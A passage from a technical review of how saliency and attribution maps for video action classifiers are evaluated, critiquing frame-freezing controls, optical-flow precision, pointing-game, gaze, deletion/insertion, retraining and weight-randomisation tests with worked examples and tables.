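| Either one, with the two outputs averaged | 0.0412 | 0.0140 |
| Black frames | 0.0864 | 0.0180 |

Black frames did worst on both datasets, with about twice the divergence of the alternatives on UCF-101. The choice between earlier and later frames made little difference. This supports repeating a frame instead of inserting black ones, but it doesn't show that a completely frozen clip resembles the clips the model was trained on, because the test changed only one more group of frames in clips that already contained repeated frames.

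A replacement frame can be close to the original without being neutral. A method that perfectly reconstructed the missing frames would score zero here and remove nothing. Wijayasingha rejects interpolation for this reason. If the removed frame shows a ball between a person's hand and the ground, interpolation can estimate the ball's position from the frames on either side and restore it.

Freezing frames can make a model more confident. On UCF-101, reducing clips to a few keyframes raised the top class's score slightly on average. Wijayasingha found that MoCKEFA's frame scores were less reliable when the top class's score rose, and suggested that further changes to an already unusual clip may make the problem worse.

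Vasu and colleagues also rejected black frames as too unfamiliar. They say that copying the nearest kept frame reduces temporal dynamics "to exactly zero" while preserving appearance. This is true within a block of identical frames, but their "pour water" clip still contains a jump, and whatever was visible only in the six replaced frames is lost. If the score falls, part of the reason may be that a static object was removed.

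### Controls that would isolate motion

No single change in the table isolates motion, but a combination could come close because the side effects differ.

Frozen clips are most informative when the score stays high. If a classifier still predicts "tennis serve" when the clip is frozen at most of the frames tried, it evidently doesn't need the movement, and neither missing content nor unnatural stillness is likely to explain the result. If the score falls, both remain possible explanations.

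A slow artificial pan or zoom across the still frame would help to rule out stillness as the cause of a lower score. Kim and colleagues already add such camera moves to static footage to create training questions. These moves add ordinary change between frames without moving the player's arm, and unlike Huang and colleagues' generator, they can't fill in the missing swing. If the score recovers, stillness probably caused the drop. Repeating the test with each frame in turn would rule out an unlucky choice of frame.

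Reversal is still necessary, because a classifier might combine a racket from one frame with a ball from another. Any clip made from a single frame would then get a low score, even though the classifier ignores order. Reversal keeps both objects, so it would leave this classifier's score unchanged.

The opposite control keeps the movement and changes the appearance. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic and Pock (2022) created videos in which the movement is visible during playback but no single frame gives useful information about the action. If a classifier trained on ordinary footage recognises a serve in such a video, it must be able to use motion. If it fails, the unfamiliar appearance may be the cause. Restyling only the court would be a milder test and more relevant to scene context.

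Changing the movement itself would also help, as Vasu and colleagues propose for "wash". Video generators are making such edits more practical. *Back to the Feature* (Garcia-Peraza-Herrera, 2025) generates versions of a clip that change the classifier's prediction while staying close to the original, with smooth and physically plausible movement. The search starts from the clip's first frame but doesn't hold the appearance of later frames fixed, so someone would still have to check that only the movement had changed.

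For the tennis serve, the best evidence that the classifier relies on the swing would be a score that falls when the clip is replaced with a panned still, whichever frame is used, also falls when the clip runs backwards, and stays high when the court looks different. None of these studies appears to have run all three tests on the same classifier.

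## Does relevance on moving pixels show that motion was used?

Several published evaluations of video saliency maps compare the map with an outside record, such as what moved in the clip or what people consider important. This is far easier than running the classifier again on frozen, reversed and restyled clips.

### Precision against optical flow

The Cardiff group used optical flow to evaluate selective relevance, its filter for relevance that changes over time. The group's 2020 paper took a C3D network with 74% accuracy, explained its predictions for 1,010 UCF-101 videos, and counted how many of the relevant pixels were moving:

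$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant pixels with positive optical flow}}{\text{all relevant pixels}}$$

Filtering raised the precision of deep Taylor maps from 27.8% to 41.1%, and that of Grad-CAM maps from 28.2% to 36.1%. Dropping pixels at random would have left precision about the same, so the rise shows that selective relevance preferentially keeps pixels where something moves. The smaller gain for Grad-CAM is expected because its maps of C3D have only two time steps.

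The group also measured how much of each map survived the filter and inferred that about 90% of C3D's relevance was contextual. That figure depends heavily on the threshold, for which the text gives two different values. A strict threshold lets few positions through, so it could produce a high "contextual" share even for a network that relied entirely on motion.

Precision is usually reported with recall, here the share of moving pixels that the map marks as relevant. The group couldn't compute recall because of camera motion. *Activity Recognition based on a Magnitude-Orientation Stream Network* (2017) also notes that camera motion varies widely in UCF-101. Suppose a tennis player covers 1,000 of the 12,544 pixels in a C3D frame, and the map marks exactly those pixels. With a still camera, recall is 100%. If the camera pans, the lawn and the building have flow too, and recall for the same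 map drops to 8%.

Panning also distorts precision, but in the opposite direction, because every pixel a map could mark now counts as moving. *Motion-Focused Contrastive Learning of Video Representations* (2022) partly corrects this by replacing flow with the difference in flow between neighbouring pixels, which is zero when the whole picture shifts together. But the difference is also zero inside a large object that moves as one piece, so mostly the object's outline remains. Zooming still leaves a difference everywhere, because flow grows with distance from the centre.

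It is also unclear what a random map would score. Its expected precision in a clip is the share of pixels that have flow. If a panning camera set every pixel moving in 15% of the clips, and 15% of the pixels moved in the others, a random map would average 27.75%, almost the same as the 27.8% for unfiltered deep Taylor maps. Those proportions are invented, but without the real ones it is hard to say whether 27.8% is good. Deep Taylor and Grad-CAM produce very different maps, yet their unfiltered scores are within half a point of each other, which would make sense if both were close to the random score.

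### A classifier that only looks for red balls

Even perfect precision wouldn't show that a classifier used motion. A classifier could score each frame for "red ball" and average the scores. It would never compare frames, so it couldn't use motion. For a clip of a red ball rolling across a still, grey floor, an accurate saliency map would put all the relevance on the ball, because nothing else affects the score. Every relevant pixel would be moving, so the precision would be 100%.

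In 2019, Hiley and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in ordinary maps. The filter was supposed to resolve it, but doesn't here. Suppose the ball is three pixels wide, moves one pixel per frame and has a relevance of 6 at each pixel. The table follows one pixel in the ball's path.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
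| Change | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Kept, rises only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept, rises and falls | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a full video most pixels never change, so a change of 6 would easily pass the threshold. The filter then keeps the front edge of the ball, or the front and back edges if decreases count too. It attributes a third or two thirds of the relevance to motion, respectively, when the correct share is zero, yet the precision is still 100%.

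The result also depends on speed in an odd way. If the ball moves three pixels per frame, each pixel in its path is relevant in only one frame. Its relevance is zero both before and after, so the change is zero and the filter removes the ball completely. A slow ball therefore counts partly as motion and a fast one not at all. (The averaging in a full Sobel kernel would soften this effect.)

The group's older method, subtraction, handles this case correctly. When one frame is repeated for the whole clip, its relevance under the averaging classifier stays the same, so subtracting the two maps leaves zero everywhere. Subtraction has other problems, as the pull-up clip showed, but it does test how the classifier responds when the movement stops. Flow precision and the filter don't test this, because they never run the classifier on a different input.

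### Guided Backpropagation and moving edges

Guided Backpropagation had the highest precision in the group's evaluation, at 47.5%, but its maps hardly agreed with those from the other methods. It may have found motion that the others missed, or it may just mark edges. The filter removes steady relevance, so it would remove the edges of a still building but keep some of the edges of a swinging racket, which move to new pixels. An ordinary edge detector followed by the same filter would probably reach a good precision without any classifier.

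Research on photographs makes the second explanation more likely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector, and warned that people can't distinguish the two by eye. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concluded that Guided Backpropagation partially reconstructs the image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors".

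Deep Taylor maps have a weakness similar to Guided Backpropagation's, so even if Guided Backpropagation is set aside as an outlier, agreement among the remaining methods is not enough reason to trust them. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, randomised the last layers of image classifiers and found that the maps from both methods barely changed, apart from occasional sign flips in the deep Taylor maps. A map that doesn't depend on the last layer can't explain the prediction, because that layer determines the predicted class.

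This happens in deep Taylor decomposition because each layer passes down only positive shares of relevance. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left-right split is 67 to 33 after one layer, 56 to 44 after two and 52 to 48 after three. If it starts on the right, the figures are reversed. After a few more layers, the two starting points give almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such steps converge like this under fairly general conditions. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

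They tested networks for still images, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the C3D maps from the 2020 evaluation. But C3D also ends in fully connected layers, which satisfy the conditions of the proof. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) adds the objection that the theory can justify any explanation if the root points (reference inputs without the evidence) may vary with the input.

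This weakens the conclusion that C3D was about 90% contextual. Agreement between methods is good evidence only if each method depends on what the network learned. C3D's first layers compare neighbouring frames, so a map that reflects mainly those layers could highlight movement that the later layers ignore, or miss movement that the later layers rely on.

### What such maps are good for

The case for selective relevance is mainly practical. An ordinary relevance map of a tennis serve highlights the lawn, the building and the player, and a viewer has to search through them all. The filter removes the steady highlights and leaves a few places to inspect. The rise in precision shows that a larger share of the remaining places are moving. This can help an operator watching a live feed, even if the classifier recognised the racket by its shape.

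Relevance on still pixels is more informative than relevance on moving ones, because a still object, such as a basketball backboard, has no movement for the classifier to use. With a fixed camera, low flow precision can therefore be a warning sign that the classifier relies on scene context, provided that the map is faithful. But a kernel may detect a moving arm by comparing it with the wall behind it, in which case some of the relevance would fall on the wall.

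High precision doesn't show that the classifier used motion, and it is even weaker evidence when the explanation method is designed to produce it. The frame mask of Vasu and colleagues has this problem for classifiers with a single output, because one of its training terms favours frames with a lot of optical flow.

### Boxes around people and objects

A more common criterion is the pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant point in a map falls inside a box that a person drew around the action or object. *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2023) uses a pointing test to evaluate its masks that follow optical flow. Li and colleagues (2021) used the game to study STEP, the method that searches for a small region sufficient for the prediction. They counted a hit if the most relevant point was inside the box or within seven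 pixels of it.

The tests used two classifiers, R(2+1)D and R50L. R50L processes each frame with a convolutional network and passes the results to a recurrent one. In UCF101-24, a part of UCF-101, the boxes surround people performing actions, and in EPIC-Object, a set of kitchen clips, they surround the labelled objects. The table gives the percentage of hits for five of the ten methods.

| Method | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, R50L | EPIC-Object, R(2+1)D | EPIC-Object, R50L |
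|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | 56.1 | 53.1 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.3 | 27.3 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 46.7 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Gradient | 31.8 | 26.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Gradient times input | 15.7 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

STEP had the best score in every column. The kitchen scores are low partly because the objects are small, the camera moves quickly and the annotators drew boxes on only one frame in every 30.

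The results include no comparison with a random map or one that always points to the centre. In a 112-by-112 frame, a random point would hit a box of 30 by 60 pixels about 26% of the time with the seven-pixel tolerance, and 14% without it. People also tend to film the action near the middle, so always pointing to the centre could score well too. In a benchmark on photographs in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), always choosing the centre scored 27.8%.

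A map's sharpness also affects its score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined a popular version of the game in which a map scores a hit if any of the points tied for its highest value lies on the object, which favours methods that give whole regions the same value. When the paper averaged every image map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares, the leading methods' scores moved closer together. Li and colleagues smoothed STEP's masks with a fairly wide filter before scoring them, which may have moved the highest point towards the middle of the selected region. Some of STEP's lead over the noisy gradient maps could therefore come from smoothness.

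A more basic problem is that the box shows where a person would look for the evidence, and the classifier may have found it elsewhere. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) points out that the pointing game and two related scores all assume that a good map overlaps the human's box. If a classifier recognises basketball by the backboard, a faithful map highlights the backboard and is scored as a miss. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that such misses may give the most insight, though it also defends the game as a rough check. If many methods score well, the classifier probably relies on the labelled objects to a significant degree.

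Even then, a hit doesn't show that the classifier used motion. The box around a tennis player contains the white shirt, the posture and the swing, and it moves with the player. The pointing game on UCF101-24, much like flow precision, therefore can't separate a person's motion from their appearance.

### Where people look

Human gaze could be a better reference than a box because people's eyes follow events as they happen. *Actions in the Eye* (2013) recorded the eye movements of people recognising actions in film and sports clips, and researchers have since compared such recordings with the attention of neural networks. But gaze depends on the task. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 12 of the 19 observers for the Hollywood-2 film clips were recognising actions, four were recognising the context and three had no task. Someone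 who wants a classifier's map to match human gaze would first have to choose among these groups.

A map can also match gaze without using motion. In *Moving Forward with Video Saliency*, Agrawal, Wanner and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where people look in a video. They scored each model on a scale where 0% is a prediction based only on people's tendency to look at the centre, and 100% is an estimate of the best possible prediction.

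| Model | LEDOV | SalTempto |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze MR, which is deliberately static | 56% | about 13% |
| SalFoM, the best model that combines frames | 75% | 58.5% |
| SalFoM with one frame repeated | 64% | 33% |

On LEDOV, a popular set of gaze recordings, the static model did more than half of what was possible. SalFoM kept about 85% of its own gain when every frame in its input was the same. Agreement with gaze on such videos therefore says little about motion. Agrawal and colleagues built SalTempto from one-minute clips of actions, including what happens before and after, so that gaze would shift more. There, the static model did badly and repeating a frame cost SalFoM 44% of its gain. (Part of this loss may come from the strangeness of frozen input.)

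Gaze on SalTempto would also be a harder test for a classifier's saliency map, but a match with gaze would not show that the classifier used motion, since a person may watch a ball because it moves while the classifier marks it because it is red. The score also needs to allow for people's tendency to look near the centre of the picture. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used still images, a map that favoured the centre predicted gaze well.

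### Named regions and steady maps

Researchers also evaluate saliency maps by asking people to name the important regions, or by checking that the map stays steady from frame to frame. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) did both for deepfake classifiers in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*. Their method adds noise to a network's internal activations and looks for the places where the noise would harm the prediction. They applied it to Xception, which receives single frames, and to a VGG11 network that receives only optical flow. The comparison is useful because any evidence that VGG11 uses must come from the flow.

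Eight annotators marked the regions of the face that gave away 27 deepfakes. The region that most of them chose appeared in Xception's explanation for 17 videos and in VGG11's for 11. Xception, which received no movement, therefore agreed better with people on this measure, though it did worse on the others. When Solopova and colleagues took the annotators' three most frequent answers as correct, 41% of the regions in Xception's explanations and 50% of those in VGG11's were right. With six possible regions, random choices would have been right about half the time, so the agreement that Solopova and colleagues call moderate may be little better than chance.

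The steadiness scores are harder to interpret. One is the overlap between the highlighted regions in consecutive frames, divided by their combined area. On deepfakes, it was 0.82 for Xception and 0.76 for VGG11. Another, the temporal consistency score, was 0.43 for Xception and 0.86 for VGG11, so the two scores rank the networks in opposite orders. The published formula for the second amounts to a simple average, which explains why:

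$$\text{temporal consistency} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of frame $i$ that the map highlights, and $N$ is the number of frames. The formula doesn't compare frames with each other, so a map that alternates between the left and right halves scores the same as one that stays on the left. If the software follows the formula, VGG11's maps covered 86% of the picture. Two unrelated maps of that size would overlap by about 0.76, which is the figure VGG11 got.

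Even a correct measure of steadiness would be a poor guide to motion. A map that marks the same patch of lawn in every frame gets a perfect overlap of 1. The map of the slow red ball gets only 0.5, because two of its three pixels overlap from one frame to the next and the two positions together cover four pixels. Selective relevance, the Cardiff group's filter, removes the lawn and keeps part of the ball. Steadiness scores are therefore highest for the relevance that the filter removes, so the two criteria can't both be right about which map is better.

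Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, encountered this conflict with networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. They compared a network that processes one frame at a time with one that combines five, measuring how strongly each network's Grad-CAM maps correlated between pairs of frames. For neighbouring frames, the correlation was 0.991 for the single-frame network and 0.997 for the five-frame network. For frames ten apart, it was 0.890 and 0.918. The single-frame network can't use motion, yet its correlations were almost as high. The two networks also outlined the ventricle about equally well, so the five-frame network may have made little use of its extra frames.

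In the five-frame network, the correlation between neighbouring maps was only 0.309 at the layer that combines the frames. The maps may have changed because the layer was gathering information over time, or because Grad-CAM was unstable there. Noh and Chan acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish these explanations, and they suggest comparing the maps with optical flow. That would show whether the maps change when the heart moves, but not whether the network used the motion, since the red ball's map also changes with movement.

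## Deletion, insertion and control tests

A saliency map can match optical flow, a person's gaze or a hand-drawn box and still fail to show what the classifier relies on. Another kind of test, which needs no human input, alters the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave this idea the form that most later work uses. Its deletion test removes pixels in order of relevance, most relevant first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should make confidence rise quickly and give a large area. Unlike the pointing game, neither test penalises a map for marking background that the network uses.

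Suppose a clip of a tennis serve has four regions of equal size, and a classifier computes its score by adding the contributions of the visible regions. The racket contributes 0.4, the player 0.2, the court 0.2 and the crowd nothing. One saliency map ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Share of the clip removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
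| Deletion, correct map | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, reversed map | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, correct map | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, reversed map | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

For this classifier, the two tests always rank maps the same way, because the two areas add up to 0.8 for any map. Real networks don't simply add up the contributions of regions, and the alteration itself also affects their output. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas can look like a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

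### Conflicting rankings

Li and colleagues, who developed STEP, tried several versions of these tests on video and got inconsistent rankings of the same methods. Some versions scored random maps above real ones; the deletion test, for example, ranked them above Grad-CAM on average. In one clip, a person could still recognise the content after 20% of the pixels were removed using the random map, and more easily than when Grad-CAM was used, yet the network's confidence was lower. Li and colleagues concluded that scattered holes act like adversarial inputs, which mislead a network without hiding anything important.

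They then tried to measure how reliable each test is, starting from two axioms. The first is that a map made by a reasonable method is more faithful than a random one. The second is that the ranking of methods should be the same from clip to clip. Their reliability score is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\, \rho(A_p, A_q)}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

where $A_p$ lists the test's scores for all the methods on clip $p$, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two such lists, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat the random map on clip $p$. Take three clips. On the first two, every method beats the random map, and the rankings correlate at 0.8. On the third, only half of them do, and its ranking correlates at 0.2 with each of the others. Then $\alpha$ is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

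Li and colleagues compared the insertion and deletion tests using a random map and five gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. They found insertion much more reliable, whether they altered small square patches or superpixels, and dropped deletion from their later comparisons.

However, the score in practice measures consistency, so a test that is consistently wrong can still score well. The weighting discounts the clip on which random maps did well, which raises the score above the 0.4 that a plain average of the three correlations would give. If the random map beat four of the five methods on every clip, each weight would be 0.2 and the weights would cancel out. $\alpha$ would then not change, even though the test would violate the first axiom almost everywhere.

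Li and colleagues observed that methods with smooth, continuous maps tended to score higher on insertion. On Something-Something V2, Grad-CAM got the best insertion score for R(2+1)D (0.54, against 0.39 for STEP), although its maps had only two time steps for 16 frames. They suggest that the network depends on continuous regions. But restoring a solid block of video also produces a more natural input than restoring scattered pixels, which would favour a smooth map even if its timing was wrong.

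For photographs, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) instead favours deletion, because its first steps stay close to the original image, while the paper's version of insertion begins with a black one. It also finds that insertion suits spread-out maps and deletion suits sharp ones. The choice of test therefore partly depends on which style of map is preferred, and a win on only one test doesn't show very much about a method.

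### Retraining and replacement

Altering an image can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the information needed for the task remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* using ImageNet, a large set of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the necessary information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had never been given such images.

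ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than a random one. One test used an artificial task with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs had been removed. On photographs, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one) did no better than random rankings.

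ROAR's main drawback is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If the original network recognised a serve by the swing, and the swing was removed because the maps correctly highlighted it, the retrained network could learn to use the court instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and the correct maps would look bad. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. In video, the hole left by a removed racket also still traces the racket's path, like the patch that followed the diver, and a retrained network could learn to use it.

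*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone, because ROAR's trends partly reflect the structure of the data. It recommends also reporting a map's total variation, which measures how much relevance changes between neighbouring pixels.

Li and colleagues ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, with R(2+1)D on part of UCF-101. With new networks trained on only the top 5% or 10% of pixels, STEP's selection gave clearly higher accuracy than any other method's. From 30% upwards, Grad-CAM was closer to STEP. This is useful independent support for STEP, but it has the same limitation, because the original network may not have used the kept regions in the same way, even though they are informative about the action.

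Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most studies instead change what replaces the removed input. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much this choice matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared filling the removed patches with a fixed intensity against attention masking, which excludes those patches from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the rankings; lower is better.

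| Ranking | Black patches | Image's lowest intensity | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored within 0.01 of random, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps scored far better than random. The black patches were outside the range of intensities in the scans, so they probably disrupted the classifier wherever they were placed. The top two methods also swapped order when the replacement changed, but their confidence intervals overlap, so it matters more that no method was clearly different from random with black patches.

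Poolpol and colleagues point out another way to make an unfair comparison. Some maps explain a particular class, while others, such as plain attention maps, are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking went from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the plain attention maps. Much of its advantage had come from knowing which class to explain. (Their classifier was only 57% accurate, and it is a single model, so the exact rankings may not carry over to others.)

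### Randomising the weights

Another control changes the network instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either in all layers at once, cumulatively from the top layer down, or in one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a saliency map that stays the same when they are randomized can't depend on that learning.

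The result of a randomisation test depends on the network as well as the method. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps for an image network after randomisation, with a correlation of 0.920, which is a fail. *READ* found correlations below 0.1 for LayerCAM and every other real method it tested on VideoMamba, so LayerCAM passes there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result can also depend on the task, since even Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built images with several objects.

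Passing the weight-randomisation check doesn't mean much by itself either. On VideoMamba, LayerCAM's map for the correct class still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77 with its map for a randomly chosen class, so the map did little to explain why the classifier chose one class over another. A classifier that only detects red balls would stop responding to red if its weights were randomised. Its map would change completely and pass the check, even though the classifier never used motion.

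### Sweeping pixels and frames separately

Ordinary deletion and insertion tests rank all the pixels of a video in one list. Vasu and colleagues argue that this can't evaluate an explanation that has separate masks for appearance and motion, so they run two sweeps. The appearance sweep blurs or restores pixels in order of the appearance mask and tracks confidence in the noun, such as "plate". The motion sweep starts from the partly blurred clip, freezes or unfreezes frames in order of the motion mask, and tracks confidence in the verb. For classifiers with one output, both sweeps track confidence in the class.

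Another test counts how often the chosen frames alone preserve the original prediction and how often removing them changes it. Counting both matters because a mask that keeps nearly everything will easily preserve the prediction.

The main baseline is Extremal Perturbation, the image method that STEP extends, with a frame mask added so that the motion sweep can include it. The table also includes STEP with a frame mask, where it had the better insertion score. EPIC-Kitchens is another video dataset filmed from the cook's point of view.

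| Dataset and classifier | Deletion, Vasu and colleagues | Deletion, extended baseline | Insertion, Vasu and colleagues | Insertion, best baseline | Predictions kept by their chosen frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, TSM | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 98% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, TimeSformer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 96% |
| EGTEA Gaze+, TSM | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 99% |
| EGTEA Gaze+, TimeSformer | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 99% |
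| Something-Something V2, TSM | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 13% |
| Something-Something V2, TimeSformer | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 41% |

The results are strong on the two kitchen datasets. The method kept between a quarter and two fifths of the frames. These frames nearly always preserved the prediction, and freezing them reduced confidence far more than freezing the frames the baseline chose. The appearance masks also had the lowest deletion scores in five of the six settings. On EPIC-Kitchens with TSM, for example, they scored 0.10, compared with 0.18 for plain Extremal Perturbation and 0.23 for STEP.

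The results are much weaker on Something-Something V2, the dataset on which motion matters most. With TSM, the chosen frames preserved only 13% of predictions. Removing them changed the prediction in 62% of clips, so they were often necessary but usually not sufficient. In the 50-clip test of the optical-flow term, the mask with the same settings kept 67.1% of frames instead of 22.1% and preserved 46.5% of predictions. Such a large gap between two samples of one dataset makes any single figure hard to rely on.

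### Does insertion reward large masks?

The appearance masks did worse than the best baseline on insertion in all six settings. Vasu and colleagues argue that this reflects a flaw in the test, which favours large masks when the mask values are nearly all 0 or 1.

Suppose a small mask selects the most important 10% of a clip and a large one selects the same 10% plus the next 20%. The two insertion curves are identical up to 10%, where confidence is 0.5. The large mask then restores its extra pixels, and confidence rises to 0.7. The small mask gives all the remaining pixels the same value of 0, so it restores them in an arbitrary order. If these pixels add nothing, its curve stays flat at 0.5. The space between the curves from 10% to 30% is a triangle, which gives the lower bound

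$$\text{AUC}_2 - \text{AUC}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2 - a_1)^2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of the masks and $\sigma$ is the lowest slope of the large mask's curve between them. Here the slope is 1, so the bound is 0.02. If both curves then stay level until the end, the gap from 30% to 100% adds another 0.14.

The proof assumes that pixels outside a mask add nothing until the last one appears, when confidence jumps to its original value. Vasu and colleagues call this an idealisation, but for most clips the assumptions for the two masks contradict each other. The last pixel to appear will usually lie outside both masks. Just before it appears, both sweeps have restored the same pixels, so the classifier must give the same confidence, yet the proof requires 0.5 in one case and 0.7 in the other. In practice, the small mask's curve would catch up as the useful pixels appeared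 by chance.

Another assumption is that restoring more of a clip never lowers confidence. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, *READ* found that VideoMamba could be more accurate with a moderate number of well-chosen frames than with the whole clip.

Vasu and colleagues obtained better evidence by also testing the claim without these assumptions. They built artificial masks of different sizes, taking a fixed share of the pixels, called the precision, from a gradient ranking and choosing the rest at random.

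| Precision | Insertion, 5% mask | Insertion, 60% mask | Deletion, 5% mask | Deletion, 60% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Size clearly affects insertion more. At 90% precision, the larger mask raised the insertion score by 61% and improved the deletion score by only 10%. But the same figures are awkward for deletion. Raising precision from 10% to 90% in a small mask also improved its deletion score by only 10%. Deletion is less sensitive to size, then, but here it was hardly more sensitive to whether the mask had selected the right pixels. (The gradient ranking may itself be poor, which would make precision matter less than it should.)

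Mask size can't explain all the insertion results. With TimeSformer on both kitchen datasets, Vasu and colleagues' motion masks got the best insertion scores while keeping far fewer frames than the baselines.

### Other ways to get a low deletion score

Vasu and colleagues describe running the appearance sweep after freezing the frames outside the motion mask. If freezing lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 before the first pixel is blurred, and confidence then falls in the same proportions as it would without freezing, the deletion score will be a third lower even though the pixels are ranked no better.

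The baselines offer a way to check the effect of freezing, because Extremal Perturbation and STEP each appear with and without a frame mask. Adding the frame mask lowered the appearance deletion score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.03 on average across all 12. This suggests that freezing gives a small advantage, although optimising the two masks together may also have changed which pixels the appearance mask selected. On EGTEA Gaze+ with TSM, the method led plain Extremal Perturbation by 0.16, far more than an effect of that size could explain. On Something-Something V2 it led by only 0.03, and Extremal Perturbation with a frame mask did better than the method.

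The advantage could also be larger for Vasu and colleagues' own masks, which freeze more frames than the baselines' masks do. The collapse of the motion mask at very small separation weights is an extreme case. On 20 clips from Something-Something V2, it came with a drop in the appearance deletion score from 0.134 to 0.018, which would be an excellent result if the insertion scores hadn't fallen sharply too. They rightly warn that a low deletion score is not enough by itself. It would help to run every method's appearance sweep on the same unfrozen clip, or to divide each curve by its starting confidence. (The formula printed for the appearance sweep in fact uses the unfrozen clip, so it is unclear which version the software ran.)

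A related problem is that the sweeps alter the clip in the same two ways that the method uses to learn its masks. Vasu and colleagues also tuned their loss weights for low deletion and high insertion scores, over 100 trials on held-out clips. The comparison with the extended baselines still has some value, because they use the same kinds of alteration. But a mask can be optimized to score well under one kind of blur without correctly identifying the evidence. Li and colleagues' STEP also learns its masks with blur, but their insertion test avoids part of this problem by filling the missing pixels with the average of the training data.

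Random masks would also be useful. The main comparison by Vasu and colleagues has none, so it can't show how low a random mask of the same size would score.

### READ and the first frame

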